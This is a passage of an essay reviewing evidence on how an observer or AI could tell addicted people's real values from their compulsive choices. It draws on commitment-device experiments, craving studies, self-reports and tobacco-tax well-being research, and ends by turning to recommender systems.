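A wrong reward function won't necessarily fit the data poorly, either. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the usual model can explain any behaviour in which every action has some chance of occurring, whether or not the reward function it finds is the person's own. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) raises the same difficulty about drivers who don't notice every hazard. Standard IRL assumes that they see everything, so if a driver misses a patch of ice and drives onto it, the method could explain this by inferring that she values driving on ice.

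Recent work relaxes a different assumption, that the observer can only watch. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) studies people with confirmation bias, whose existing beliefs distort what they learn from experience. An inexperienced person's errors fade as she learns, so an observer can wait for them to pass, but confirmation bias doesn't fade, and the observer can't separate it from her preferences however long it watches. The paper proves that the observer can separate them by intervening with a series of trials without rewards.

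The proof covers biases that depend on a person's beliefs, and addiction may not be one of those, since a cue can draw someone to a drug she knows is worthless. But the approach might work for addiction too. For example, hiding the reminders of drinking at the bar while still selling alcohol would intervene on "wanting" without changing the value of the drink.

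## Choices that may reveal a conflict: commitment, price, delay and cues

If a drinker asks a friend to hold her money so that her next drink is harder to get, her request is better evidence of a conflict than her purchases, however many there are. Someone who drinks against her better judgement may have a reason to do this, while a contented drinker has none. Researchers have offered choices of this sort to smokers, drinkers and phone users, and have studied how drug users respond to money, delay, craving and cues. Some of these choices distinguish people whose purchases look alike, but most also have a more ordinary explanation than conflict.

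### Paying to stay sober

Models of temptation and present bias predict that people who know their own weakness will sometimes pay to restrict their later choices. Becker and Murphy's consistent planner would not pay, because she expects to choose well when the time comes.

Schilbach (2019), in *Alcohol and Self-Control*, tested this with 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai, India, who reported having between three and nine drinks a day. The men visited an office every evening for three weeks and took a breath test. One group chose each week how the office would pay them. They could take 60 rupees for arriving with alcohol on their breath and 120 for arriving sober, or they could take a flat sum whatever the test showed. At each session a man made this choice for three different flat sums, and the surveyors then picked one of his three answers at random to carry out:

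| Flat sum on offer | Effect on a man's pay of choosing pay for sobriety | Share who chose pay for sobriety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90 rupees | 30 more if sober, 30 less if not | about two-thirds |
| 120 rupees | no change if sober, 60 less if not | about half |
| 150 rupees | 30 less if sober, 90 less if not | about a third |

A man who expects to be sober most evenings could choose the incentive in the first row just to earn more. Choosing it in the last row loses him money on every visit, even if he always arrives sober. The men earned about 300 rupees a day, so a third of them gave up at least a tenth of a day's earnings per visit to make arriving drunk more expensive.

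The drivers don't seem to have misunderstood the offer. The surveyors checked that they understood it, and the share choosing the incentive rose slightly over time. Men who expected to arrive sober more often were also more likely to choose it, which random mistakes wouldn't explain. Social pressure is harder to exclude, since a man may want to look respectable to the person holding the breathalyser. Schilbach concedes this but points out that the sums were large for these men, and that most studies of commitment involve similar pressure and find little willingness to pay. In one he lists, 59 per cent of American students accepted a restriction on their future choices when it was free, and 9 per cent when it cost 25 cents. The drivers may have found it easier to pay because the money came from the study.

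The men were willing to pay for the incentive to stay sober, but it is less clear what they wanted from it. Paying them to arrive sober raised the share who did by 13 percentage points, or about a third, and cut drinking before the visit by about one drink, from nearly three. But reported drinking over the whole day fell by only about 0.3 drinks, too little to distinguish from no change, because the men mostly moved their drinking to later in the evening. Perhaps they wanted to work sober and drink afterwards, in which case the arrangement suited them. Or perhaps they wanted to drink less altogether, as many told the surveyors, and the incentive didn't cover the hours after the visit. An AI that took their choice as proof that they didn't value drinking would be going beyond the evidence.

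The drunker a man was when he chose, the less likely he was to opt to be paid for staying sober. Alcohol may have affected the choice, or the incentive may have been worth more to men who were already staying sober.

### What a refusal shows

Most people turn such offers down. *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) reports a trial in which a bank in the Philippines offered smokers a savings account that paid no interest. Smokers deposited money for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned all the money to those who passed and gave it to charity if they failed. Of the 781 smokers offered the account, 83 (11 per cent) accepted, although 72 per cent had said they wanted to stop smoking at some point in their lives.

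Many of the other smokers had said that they wanted to quit later and not now, so their refusal need not mean that they were content to smoke or insincere about quitting. A smoker may also refuse because he expects to quit without help, expects to fail and lose the money, or doesn't trust the bank. Convenience mattered too. Take-up was 12 per cent when a collector came round each week and 4 per cent when the smoker had to go to a branch, although the two groups probably wanted to quit about equally.

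A later result is also evidence against the idea that smokers who refused the account were content to keep smoking. After twelve months, the researchers gave a surprise test to everyone they could find. In the largest round of the experiment, 18 per cent of the tested smokers who had declined the account passed, compared with 14 per cent of those who had never been offered it. If smokers had declined because they valued cigarettes, they should have done worse than those who never had the offer.

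Accepting such an account can be much stronger evidence about conflict than refusing one, as some invented figures show. Suppose that half of a group of smokers are in conflict about smoking, and that 20 per cent of these would take one, as would 2 per cent of the contented smokers. Total take-up is then 11 per cent, as in the Philippines. A smoker who accepts has about a 91 per cent chance (0.10/0.11) of being in conflict. A smoker who refuses has about a 45 per cent chance (0.40/0.89), only slightly below the 50 per cent an observer would have started with.

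That calculation assumes that contented people rarely accept. If 12 per cent of the conflicted smokers and 10 per cent of the contented ones took the account, total take-up would still be 11 per cent, but only about 55 per cent of those who accepted would be conflicted.

*Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) suggests that people may accept commitment contracts for reasons other than a wish to bind themselves. The researchers offered 1,248 members of an American gym a choice between $80 outright and $80 only if they visited at least 8, 12 or 16 times in four weeks. Between 32 and 64 per cent took the conditional payment, depending on the target. The researchers then offered $80 on condition that members went *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times, and 27 to 34 per cent accepted. In a later version of the paper, they report that about half of the people who took a contract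 to exercise more also took one to exercise less. Few people can need help with both, so some members probably misjudged what the offers were worth, and some may have felt that they ought to say yes.

Self-knowledge can make people less willing to commit. When the researchers told members how often they had been going, and that people at this gym tended to overestimate their future visits, fewer took the contracts to go more often. Someone who recognizes her weakness may realize she is likely to miss the target and lose the $80.

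Carrera and colleagues suggest a finer measure, which would also work for drinking. The drinker has about six dry evenings a month. If someone offered to pay her for each one and she wanted only the money, a $1 rise in the rate should be worth about $6 to her. If she would give up $9 for the rise, the extra $3 suggests that she also wants the incentive to stay dry. Gym members valued being motivated to make an extra visit at between $1.78 and $3.00 on average. This measure was unrelated to who took the commitment contracts, which is another reason not to read too much into one acceptance.

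### Broken commitments

In the Philippines, 66 per cent of the smokers who opened an account failed the six-month test and lost their money. *When Commitment Fails* (John, 2018) describes an experiment in which people with low incomes chose their own savings plan and the penalty for abandoning it, and 55 per cent defaulted.

Signing was evidence that the smokers wanted to quit, because someone with no wish to quit would not have handed over money that he could recover only by quitting. That evidence still stands even though, on the days when they smoked, they in a sense wanted cigarettes more than the money. Giné and colleagues think that some of the smokers overestimated their willpower, while others knew the odds and wanted to make a serious attempt. The deposits fit either account. Those who failed had all opened with the minimum of 50 pesos, about a dollar, and made 7 deposits on average,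 while those who passed made 21. Similarly, John suggests that many savers had chosen penalties too small to hold them to their plans.

The offer raised smokers' chance of passing the twelve-month test by 3 to 6 percentage points compared with smokers who did not receive it, even though no money depended on the result by then. So a commitment can express a sincere wish even if it fails two times in three.

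### Limits that cost nothing

Take-up is much higher when the restriction is free and easy to use. For *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults and gave some of them an app that let them set daily time limits for other apps on their phones. Any change to a limit took effect only the next day. Nobody paid these participants to set limits, yet 78 per cent set limits that constrained their use and kept using them through the last weeks of the experiment. Over twelve weeks the limits cut their use of social media, web browsers and YouTube by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent.

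These choices are less open to the gym objection. On any day, a participant could drop her limit starting the next day, so keeping it for weeks meant endorsing it repeatedly. People who set tighter limits also tended to score higher on survey measures of phone addiction. However, the surveys guided participants through setting limits to match their ideal use, and people who sign up for a study of screen time may be unusually worried about their own use.

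From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of the use they measured, which Brookings (2026) rounds to about a third. The limits alone account for 22 minutes a day. Adding a model in which using an app less today makes it less appealing tomorrow brings the total to 48 minutes. The estimate counts as excess any use beyond what a person would have chosen for herself in advance. So it measures how much her earlier and later choices differ, and assumes the earlier one was right.

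### Prices and rewards

People with addictions often respond to offers of money to stop, so their behaviour is not like a reflex. Contingency management, a treatment that rewards patients with cash, vouchers or prizes for passing drug tests, relies on this. Giné and colleagues describe two trials with American smokers by Kevin Volpp and others. In one, modest bonuses at a veterans' hospital led more people to quit for a while but not for good. In the other, a workplace programme that paid $250 for passing a test at six months and $400 at twelve months raised lasting quits by 5.8 percentage points. When Allcott and colleagues paid phone users $2.50 for each hour by which they cut their use, it fell by 56 minutes a day, and it was still 19 minutes lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped.

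The phone users had known about the payments three weeks in advance. Becker and Murphy's planner would have started cutting down at once. The participants correctly predicted that the payments would change their later habits, but their early response was at most small, about 12 per cent of a fully forward-looking user's response. Evidently, people can understand a habit without acting on that understanding.

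*Effects of buprenorphine sublingual tablet maintenance on opioid drug-seeking behavior by humans* (2002) describes a laboratory experiment in which 14 heroin-dependent outpatients chose between money and hydromorphone, an opioid painkiller. Each patient made these choices on four different schedules of buprenorphine, a longer-acting opioid that doctors use to treat addiction. This kind of experiment can show how much money it takes for people to choose money over a drug, and whether the medicine lowers that amount. It can't show why the medicine has this effect, because buprenorphine might weaken the urge for hydromorphone, relieve the withdrawal that made hydromorphone useful, or blunt the high.

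A later trial helps a little because it measured craving as well as use. In *Craving and personal functioning as mediators of extended‐release buprenorphine efficacy*, patients who received long-acting buprenorphine had about 13 per cent more opioid-free days than patients on standard treatment. The analysis attributes part of this difference, about 5 per cent more opioid-free days, to a fall in how much patients felt they needed the drug. But patients may feel they need a drug because of a bare urge or because they really need relief.

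### Do addicted people choose?

The psychologist Gene Heyman and the philosopher Hanna Pickard argue from evidence of this kind that addicted people choose to use drugs. Heyman thinks their choices work like anyone else's, except that immediate rewards beat larger delayed ones. Pickard stresses that drugs often serve a purpose, such as relief from misery, for people with few better options. Henden, Melberg and Røgeberg (2013), in *Addiction*, set out the case for this view. Drug users respond to prices, the fear of arrest and becoming parents, and most addicts stop by their mid-thirties, often without treatment. An irresistible desire shouldn't respond to such things, because nothing can compete with it.

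Henden and colleagues accept that addicts choose but deny that compulsion requires an irresistible desire. Someone who compulsively washes her hands may do it carefully and on purpose. In one treatment, a therapist asks a patient who fears contamination to pat a dog and then wait longer each time before washing. Patients couldn't follow these instructions if they had no control, yet psychiatrists call their washing compulsive. On this view, addiction makes a drug much harder to refuse, but not impossible. The neuroscientist Lewis (2011) likewise denies that addiction must be either a "disease" or a "choice", because changes in the brain can distort how a person appraises her options while she continues to choose among them.

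Robinson and Berridge propose that addiction can be a motivational compulsion, an urge that works through choice by distorting it. They also agree that addiction isn't compulsive in the way Aristotle described, as when a strong wind carries someone off. An addicted person may respond to threats and rewards, choose when to use, and resist many times. But she has to resist every time, and one failure may start a binge.

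Suppose a person who has stopped drinking resists 98 per cent of temptations, each independently of the others. Her chance of resisting 100 in a row is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. If a reward for sobriety raises her success rate to 99 per cent, the chance rises to about 37 per cent. In a trial, that reward would nearly triple abstinence, but 63 per cent of the patients would still relapse, so both Heyman and his opponents could cite the result.

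The two sides disagree more about what to call the behavior than about what happens, and the name matters little for inferring values. An addict who responds to price is not taking the drug whatever it costs, at least on the occasions when she responds. That counts against applying Bernheim and Rangel's "hot" mode to all of an addict's drug use. Her response also shows that the drug competes with other things she cares about, and roughly how much of them she will give up for it.

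A drinker's response to price doesn't show whether she buys a drink because she values it. Suppose two drinkers each buy whenever the reward from a drink plus the pull of a cue is greater than the price. If the reward is worth $4 to the first and the pull adds $1, she buys at any price below $5. If the reward is worth $1 to the second and the pull adds $4, she does the same. At a price of $3, the first gains $1 from the purchase and the second loses $2. Better price data would give a more precise estimate of the $5 total, but it wouldn't show how much of that total is reward and how much is pull.

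### What a future dose is worth

An experiment can vary how much a person craves a drug while keeping the drug on offer the same. *Addicts underestimate the power of their own craving* (Jarrett, 2007) describes an experiment by Badger, Loewenstein and colleagues with 13 people taking buprenorphine to treat heroin addiction. The patients made real choices between cash and an extra dose of buprenorphine, to be taken five days later, when their next regular dose would be overdue. They chose either just before receiving a regular dose, when they were craving, or just after it.

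Patients valued a later extra dose at a median of $60 when they were craving and $35 just after a dose. The extra dose was the same in both cases, and so was the state they would be in when they took it, so someone with a settled view of its worth should have named the same price both times. Craving patients valued an extra dose right away at $75.

The researchers concluded that people who have just had a dose underestimate how strongly they will want one later. In five days the patients would be craving again, and the $60 price they gave while craving was a better forecast of how they would feel then than the calm price of $35. An observer who trusts only calm choices may therefore overlook something real about the hours of craving. But the patients were going to get their regular dose anyway, so the extra one wasn't their only prospect of relief, and the $75 price may mostly reflect the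 craving of the moment. The experiment shows that at least one of the two prices, calm or craving, is a wrong measure of what the dose was worth. An observer can't tell which without knowing how much good the dose did.

Thirteen people is a small sample, and money is hard to interpret as a measure of value when participants might spend it on heroin. A later study of methadone patients, *A neuroeconomic signature of opioid craving*, points to the same conclusion. The patients generally bid less for items they associated more closely with drugs, as one would expect of people in treatment. This reluctance weakened when a patient's craving was higher than usual. Such a shift within one person is hard to explain by stable tastes, though it could still reflect a need that comes and goes.

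### Changing one's mind as the drug gets closer

If nothing else changes, a contented drinker who decides on Monday to drink on Saturday should still want to drink when Saturday comes. Giordano, Bickel and colleagues describe the opposite pattern, in which someone intends to abstain and then uses later the same day, when the drug is at hand and the benefits of abstaining are still distant. Hyperbolic discounting would produce this pattern, and so would a cue that appears after the person decides to abstain.

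Craving may also make people more impatient. According to *Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting*, Giordano and colleagues asked 13 opioid-dependent outpatients to choose between smaller amounts of money or heroin now and larger amounts later. The patients discounted delayed rewards more steeply five days after a dose of buprenorphine than two hours after one. Suppose that using now is worth 6 to a person and that abstaining brings her a benefit of 10 tomorrow. If she divides a benefit by 1.5 when it is a day away, abstaining is worth about 6.7 and she abstains. If deprivation makes her divide by 2, abstaining is worth 5 and she uses, even though the benefits of both options are the same as before.

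The patients became more impatient about money as well as heroin. If "wanting" for the drug were the only cause, only the heroin choices should have changed, unless the patients saw the money as a way to buy heroin. The finding may not generalise, though, because results differ considerably between studies, as the review's title indicates.

A change of mind is weak evidence of compulsion on its own. People also cancel planned runs and order desserts they meant to skip, and sometimes they have good company or good news on Saturday that they didn't foresee when they made a plan on Monday. The evidence is stronger if a person repeatedly changes her mind in the same way, always as the drug comes within reach, and returns to her original view each time afterward.

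### Cues and hunger

Drug use follows cues. Robinson and Berridge cite a meta-analysis in which a one-unit rise in measures of cues and craving was associated with more than double the odds of later use or relapse. Part of this association may arise because people who have already decided to drink go where alcohol is available, and so encounter more cues.

A choice caused by a cue may still express a value. A woman who wasn't thinking of food smells bread, feels hungry and buys a loaf. She might have walked past without the smell, but she was hungry and the bread did her good. Cues often remind people of things they have reason to want. The body's state can also change what a thing is worth, so a preference that comes and goes with hunger may be accurate every time.

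Robinson and Berridge compare motivational compulsion to starvation. Starving people dream about food, can't take their eyes off it and find it nearly impossible to refuse. The comparison shows how strong the urge can be, but a starving person is also right to want food. Their other example is people born without leptin, a hormone that signals fullness. They crave food constantly although they are obese, and their brains respond strongly to food cues even after a meal. Someone who watched only the eating might find the two groups equally driven. The groups differ in whether the food meets a need, and an observer can't tell that from how compulsive or cue-dependent the eating is.

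Whether people try to avoid cues may reveal more than whether they respond to them. About 95 per cent of the smokers offered the savings account in the Philippines said that certain situations made them want to smoke, so sensitivity to cues hardly distinguished one smoker from another. But 66 per cent of those who took the account said they tried to avoid such situations, compared with 51 per cent of those who declined. Similarly, a hungry person doesn't usually cross the road to avoid a bakery. If she does, she is probably on a diet, and an observer would learn more about what she values from the detour than from her hunger.

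## What people with addictions say about pleasure, craving and quitting

Someone who crosses the road to avoid a bakery can also say why she did it. Asking is easy, and it can distinguish feelings and wishes that purchases don't. An observer can ask a drinker how much she enjoys a drink, how much she wants another and whether she would like to quit. Her answers may well conflict. She may also be wrong about herself, or adjust her answers to suit the people she is with.

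### Whether the pleasure fades

Many people assume that alcoholics stop enjoying alcohol. To test this, King, Vena and colleagues (2021), in *Subjective Responses to Alcohol in the Development and Maintenance of Alcohol Use Disorder*, gave the same people the same dose of alcohol at three points over ten years. Their study, the Chicago Social Drinking Project, began with 190 drinkers aged 21 to 35. Some drank lightly and some heavily, but none was dependent on alcohol. At each stage a participant came to the laboratory twice. On one visit she drank the equivalent of about four drinks for someone weighing 70 kilograms, and on the other a placebo with a faint taste of alcohol. Nobody told her which was which. (She heard only that the cup might hold a stimulant, a sedative, alcohol, a placebo or some mixture.)

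After drinking, participants marked two 100-millimetre lines to show how much they liked the effect they were feeling and how much they would like more of what they had drunk. The researchers subtracted the placebo ratings from the alcohol ratings.

By the end, 39 of the 184 people still in the study (21 per cent) had alcohol use disorder. At the first session, these 39 had liked the alcohol more than the others did. Over the decade, their ratings of how much they wanted more alcohol rose relative to the others', and their liking stayed high.

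Accounts differ on whether liking also rose. King and colleagues say in their discussion that it stayed "high and stable", but in their results they say that it rose by an amount that was not statistically significant. The University of Chicago's news article *Increase in pleasurable effects of alcohol over time* lists liking among the responses that had become stronger since the start, and quotes King as saying that the pleasurable effects grow. The article has some basis, because ratings of stimulation did rise significantly, and most people would call feeling energised or excited pleasant.

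It is unclear whether wanting rose more than liking. Relative to people without the disorder, wanting rose by an estimated 2.2 and liking by an estimated 1.1, in the units of the statistical model. The 95 per cent range for liking runs from about −0.1 to 2.3, so liking may not have risen at all, or may have risen as much as wanting. King and colleagues didn't test whether the two rises differed. If the errors in the two estimates were independent, the gap would be about 1.2 times its standard error, short of the usual cut-off of about 2. The same people gave both ratings, so the errors are probably correlated, which would make the gap somewhat more certain. The study is therefore much better evidence that liking didn't collapse than that wanting rose more than liking.

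King thinks the belief that alcoholics lose their pleasure in drinking comes from what patients say when they enter treatment. Talking to someone whose job is to help them stop may affect what those patients say, but their addiction may also be more severe. Ray, Green and Grodin (2021), in *Neurobiological Models of Alcohol Use Disorder in Humans*, point out that the Chicago participants were well educated and that their disorder was often fairly mild. About half of the 39 met only the criteria for a mild case. People who reach the age of 25 without a drinking problem may also be unusually resilient. Pleasure could still fade in more severe cases, and the Chicago study would have missed it.

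*Real-Time Assessment of Alcohol Reward, Stimulation, and Negative Affect* (2025) followed 221 drinkers in daily life, some with moderate or severe alcohol use disorder. Participants answered questions on their phones during three hours of an ordinary drinking session and three hours with soft drinks. The 120 with the disorder had 8.5 alcoholic drinks on average, and the other 101 had 3.7. Those with the disorder liked the effects for most of the session, even if they also had depression. Alcohol slightly relieved sadness, stress and anxiety in people with and without the disorder. The drinkers with the disorder seem to still enjoy alcohol, rather than drink mainly to feel less bad.

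People with a moderate or severe disorder also wanted alcohol more than people with a mild one did, although drinking it raised liking by a similar amount in both groups. Incentive sensitization would produce this pattern. The paper's discussion describes liking as higher in the more severe group too, which doesn't match the results. The researchers also excluded anyone who currently wanted to stop drinking, so the study can't show whether the people an AI is most likely to misjudge, those who want to stop, still enjoy alcohol.

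In incentive-sensitization theory, wanting must outgrow liking, but liking need not fall. An AI that looked for addiction only among people who no longer enjoy what they consume would miss many of the drinkers in both studies. The AI would also be wrong to treat their enjoyment as approval of their drinking. In the Chicago project, people with the disorder liked alcohol more as a group than the others did, yet 49 per cent of them had sought help or advice about their drinking or seriously considered it, compared with 8 per cent of the others.

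### Two scales with no common unit

Ratings are a poor way to check whether wanting has outgrown liking, because people mark each on a separate line, and a millimetre on one line doesn't measure the same thing as a millimetre on the other. A drinker who marks 60 for liking and 70 for wanting doesn't necessarily want the drink more than she likes it.

Comparing changes doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a drinker first marks her liking at 80 and her wanting at 30, and both double in strength over the next ten years. Her mark for wanting can rise by 30, to 60, but her mark for liking can rise by only 20, because the line ends at 100. A researcher who compared the two rises would conclude that wanting had grown more than liking, when both had doubled.

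Ratings can still show whether wanting and liking rose or fell. If wanting rises and liking falls, stretching or squeezing either scale won't reverse that. If both rise, the ratings alone can't show which rose more. This makes the Chicago result hard to use, because liking may or may not have risen.

Researchers could compare drinkers who give the same liking rating after the same dose and check whether those with alcohol use disorder report more wanting. This doesn't require the liking and wanting scales to share a unit, as subtracting one from the other does, but it still assumes that people use the scales in similar ways.

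The question about wanting more also covers only part of what the theory calls "wanting", which need not be conscious. The Chicago participants rated a conscious wish after having a drink whose contents they hadn't been told, in a room made to look like a living room. These conditions are unlike those of someone buying alcohol at a corner shop in the early evening. Someone who likes how she feels also has a good reason to want more, so her rating for wanting may partly measure her enjoyment.

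### Working for a drug that seems to do nothing

In an experiment by Marian Fischman, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. In Fischman's account, which Robinson and Berridge quote, the users often insisted afterwards that they had tried both buttons equally and that both gave a placebo, but her data showed that they kept choosing cocaine.

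Lamb, Preston and colleagues (1991), in *The reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in post-addicts*, found something similar in five people who had used heroin. The volunteers had to press a lever 3,000 times to earn one injection. They didn't keep this up for a placebo, but four of the five did for 3.75 milligrams of morphine, although they reported no effects that differed from a placebo's. They reported liking the drug at the highest dose, 30 milligrams.

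Robinson and Berridge interpret such cases as "wanting" without conscious desire or pleasure. That is plausible, but perhaps the low dose gave a faint lift or slight relief that the questionnaires were too crude to detect. Fischman's volunteers rated the effects of 16 and 32 milligrams of cocaine similarly but clearly preferred 32, so people's choices can reflect differences that their ratings miss. In Lamb and colleagues' experiment, each dose was available for a week, which gave the volunteers time to learn from an effect they could hardly describe.

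Cases like these seem to be exceptions. According to *Relationship between oral d-amphetamine self-administration*, people's ratings of a drug generally agree with whether they take it, though some studies have found otherwise. *Individual differences in the reinforcing and subjective effects of amphetamine and diazepam* (1986) reports both patterns. People who chose amphetamine over a placebo felt euphoric on it, and people who preferred the placebo felt anxious and depressed on the drug. But those who consistently chose diazepam, a sedative, reported hardly any effect from it.

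The pull of a low dose may also be fairly easy to overcome with money. In *Reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in human opioid abusers*, Heishman, Schuh and Schuster raised the cash alternative to $2. Their volunteers then worked less for the lowest dose of morphine that had previously kept them working, but no less for the highest dose.

Fischman's volunteers probably weren't lying, and an AI that asked them what they wanted would have had no reason to think they were. But they were mistaken about what they had just done. A log of their button presses would correct that mistake without showing they were wrong to call the dose worthless. If the dose had no effect they could notice, "worthless" seems a fair description, and the AI would do better to believe them about the dose than to infer from the pressing that they valued it.

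### Craving as a forecast

People who report more craving are more likely to use a drug later. Robinson and Berridge cite a doubling of the odds, which is a modest increase for any one person. If a woman has a 20 per cent chance of drinking tonight, her odds are 1 to 4. Doubling them gives 1 to 2, or a 33 per cent chance, so she will probably still stay sober.

The craving people report also depends on where they are. Robinson and Berridge say that cocaine craving is closely tied to use in people's normal surroundings, especially under stress, and is weaker in an unfamiliar or intimidating laboratory. Asking people about craving by phone at the right moment should therefore predict drug use better than asking them once a month at a clinic.

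Even an accurate prediction of someone's drug use reveals little about their reasons for it. In the Chicago project, ratings of liking and of wanting more at the first session predicted later heavy drinking equally well, but only weakly. Each rating had a correlation of 0.19 with later heavy drinking and accounted for less than 4 per cent of the variation between people. An AI could use either rating to predict who would drink heavily without learning whether they would drink for pleasure.

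### Wishes to quit

Estimates of how many smokers want to quit vary widely. *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?* (Gruber and Mullainathan, 2002) cites a figure of eight in ten American smokers from the early 1990s. *Smoking Bans, Cigarette Prices and Life Satisfaction* (Odermatt and Stutzer, 2015) puts the share at roughly a third of European smokers. The estimates come from different countries and decades, and also from different questions. More people are likely to say yes to "Would you like to quit?" than to "Have you tried to quit lately?" People diagnosed with an addiction don't necessarily want to stop either. All 120 people with alcohol use disorder in the daily-life study had joined on the understanding that they didn't currently want to stop drinking.

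What people say about quitting can be nearly useless for predicting whether they will quit. Gruber and Mullainathan report that American high-school seniors who smoked were too optimistic about quitting. Of the seniors who had smoked more than a pack a day and said they wouldn't be smoking in five years, 74 per cent were still smoking, compared with 72 per cent of equally heavy smokers who had said they would be.

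But these students were making a prediction, whereas a wish to quit can be sincere even if the person doesn't manage it, as it probably was for the smokers who lost their deposits. An observer should therefore be wary of discounting someone's stated values because she has often failed to act on them. We would expect someone with an addiction to fail often whether or not she means what she says.

Mood is a better reason to doubt what people say about wanting to quit. Gruber and Mullainathan note that people report being less happy if the interviewer has just asked about dating, and that their mood at the time has a large effect on their answers. Those findings concern happiness, but a wish to quit is probably just as easy to sway. A drinker with a hangover may say she is giving up wine and feel differently a few days later.

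Stigma could push her answer either way. She may tell a doctor or a disapproving sister that she wants to stop because it is the respectable thing to say, but keep quiet among friends who drink as much as she does because saying so would mean admitting to a problem. So an observer can't correct for stigma by discounting every wish to quit, but it can ask her at different times and in different company. If she says "I want to stop" at breakfast, outside the shop at six, and to her friends as well as her sister, neither mood nor company explains her answer very well.

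She may also have mixed feelings. "I want to quit" can mean that she sees no value in drinking, or that she enjoys it and hates what it does to her liver. An observer could ask her to choose between two imaginary pills, one that makes alcohol harmless and one that removes her urge to drink. If she chose the first, she probably values the drinking and objects to the damage, whereas if she chose the second, she probably doesn't value the drinking much. She would give up nothing by answering, as with anything else she says, but her answer would be more informative than a plain yes to "Do you want to quit?"

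### Taxes and smokers' happiness

A survey can avoid some of these problems by asking people how happy they are without mentioning smoking. Gruber and Mullainathan used such surveys to test the economic models of addiction, which disagree about whether a higher price makes smokers better or worse off. Odermatt and Stutzer add that the models also disagree about smoking bans:

| Model | Effect of a higher price on a smoker | Effect of a ban in bars and workplaces |
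| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistent plan (Becker and Murphy) | worse off | worse off |
| Present bias that she knows about (Gruber and Köszegi) | can be better off | can be better off |
| Temptation (Gul and Pesendorfer) | worse off | can be better off |
| Mistakes set off by cues (Bernheim and Rangel) | worse off | can be better off |

In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, a price rise doesn't help because any cigarette the smoker can afford still tempts her. A ban can help in the last two models because it keeps her away from the temptation or the cue. A present-biased smoker unaware of her bias would feel worse off after a price rise, even if it helped her in the long run.

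Gruber and Mullainathan matched cigarette taxes to surveys from the United States (1973 to 1998) and Canada (1985 to 1998). Because a tax changes who smokes, they used age, income, education and similar facts to predict how likely each person was to smoke, rather than just following the average happiness of smokers. They then checked whether likely smokers became happier or unhappier, compared with other people, when taxes rose.

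People predicted to smoke became happier when cigarette taxes rose. In the United States, each extra cent of tax lowered the share of them who called themselves "not too happy" by 0.156 percentage points. In Canada, each extra cent lowered the share who were unhappy by 0.048 points. Of the models in the table, only present bias fits this result.

The effects are so large that they are hard to believe. Gruber and Mullainathan calculate that an American tax of 50 cents would reduce a smoker's unhappiness as much as moving from the poorest quarter of the population to the richest, and that a 60 per cent cut in smoking would eliminate unhappiness among American smokers. They argue that smoking greatly harms many smokers, and they show that the result holds after controlling for unemployment, time trends and other taxes. Even so, few single changes in anyone's life could reduce unhappiness that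 much.

Later studies have mostly not supported them. Odermatt and Stutzer applied a similar method to 629,930 Europeans surveyed between 1990 and 2011 and found the opposite. When the price of cigarettes rose by 50 per cent, likely smokers' satisfaction with life fell by about 0.09 points on a four-point scale. Odermatt and Stutzer suggest that Gruber and Mullainathan may have mistaken the effects of smoking bans and other anti-smoking policies for the effects of taxes. In their own data, bans raised the life satisfaction of smokers who wanted to quit, and higher prices lowered it. This pattern fits the models of temptation and cue-triggered mistakes better than the other two.

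*Anti-smoking policies and smoker well-being* (Leicester and Levell, 2016) used a British panel from 1991 to 2008 and found some support for the idea that tobacco taxes benefit smokers. Odermatt and Stutzer object that the benefit appears only in comparison with non-smokers, whose well-being fell, so smokers may not have gained anything. They also describe an American study by Abel Brodeur, which found that taxes affected smokers' satisfaction no differently from non-smokers'. *Do Cigarette Taxes and Smoke-Free Air Laws Affect Subjective Well-Being?* (Callison, Nikaj and Zhao, 2018) reports preliminary American results in which smokers were less satisfied after taxes rose and after smoking bans came in, though the effects were largely temporary. The tax result agrees with Odermatt and Stutzer's, but the ban result is harder to reconcile with theirs.

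Smokers may be less satisfied after a tax rise simply because they have less money. The Cato Institute's *Cigarette Taxes and the Household Budget* summarises a 2025 study in which a $1 tax rise reduced the share of households buying cigarettes by only about 1 percentage point. Households that kept buying spent $33 more on cigarettes over the next three months. Those among them with below-average incomes cut their combined spending on housing, clothing, education and health care by about $48.

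A fall in smokers' average satisfaction after a cigarette tax doesn't show that every smoker was following a consistent plan. Suppose three smokers in ten are glad of the tax because it helps them cut down, and each gains 1 unit of well-being. If the other seven each lose half a unit, the average falls by 0.05 units. A survey that reported only this average would make the tax look bad for all smokers, even though it helped three in ten.

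## Recommender systems and chatbots that learn from users' behaviour

Recommender systems are programs that pick which videos, posts or products to show a user. A video service can't ask each user what she thinks of everything it shows her, so its recommender system learns mostly from what she clicks on and how long she watches. Unlike an economist studying cigarette sales, the system also acts on what it infers. If it treats a compulsive click as a sign of preference, it shows the user more of the same and then learns from her clicks on those videos too.

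Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that this loop favours impulsive behaviour because quick emotional reactions are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgements. Her argument is conceptual, but some experiments are consistent with it. In a Twitter study by Smitha Milli and others, cited in *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025), users were more satisfied with political posts chosen according to what they said they wanted than with posts chosen for engagement (how much people click, like, share and watch).

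### Overuse and addiction

Most people who scroll for longer than they meant to are not addicted. Under the World Health Organization's criteria for gaming disorder, a person has lost control over playing, gives it more and more priority over the rest of life and carries on despite the harm, typically for a year. The criteria do not specify a number of hours. A record of use could show that someone plays thirty hours a week without showing whether she has tried to cut down or has lost a job over it.

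Chatbot addiction has no agreed diagnosis. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, note that critics doubt whether it is a real condition because there is too little evidence that users suffer serious harm. Most research on recommender systems is about ordinary overuse. It is still relevant to addiction because platforms face the same difficulty in distinguishing what users pursue from what they value, but a method that works for someone who watches too many videos may fail for a compulsive gambler.

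### Long sessions

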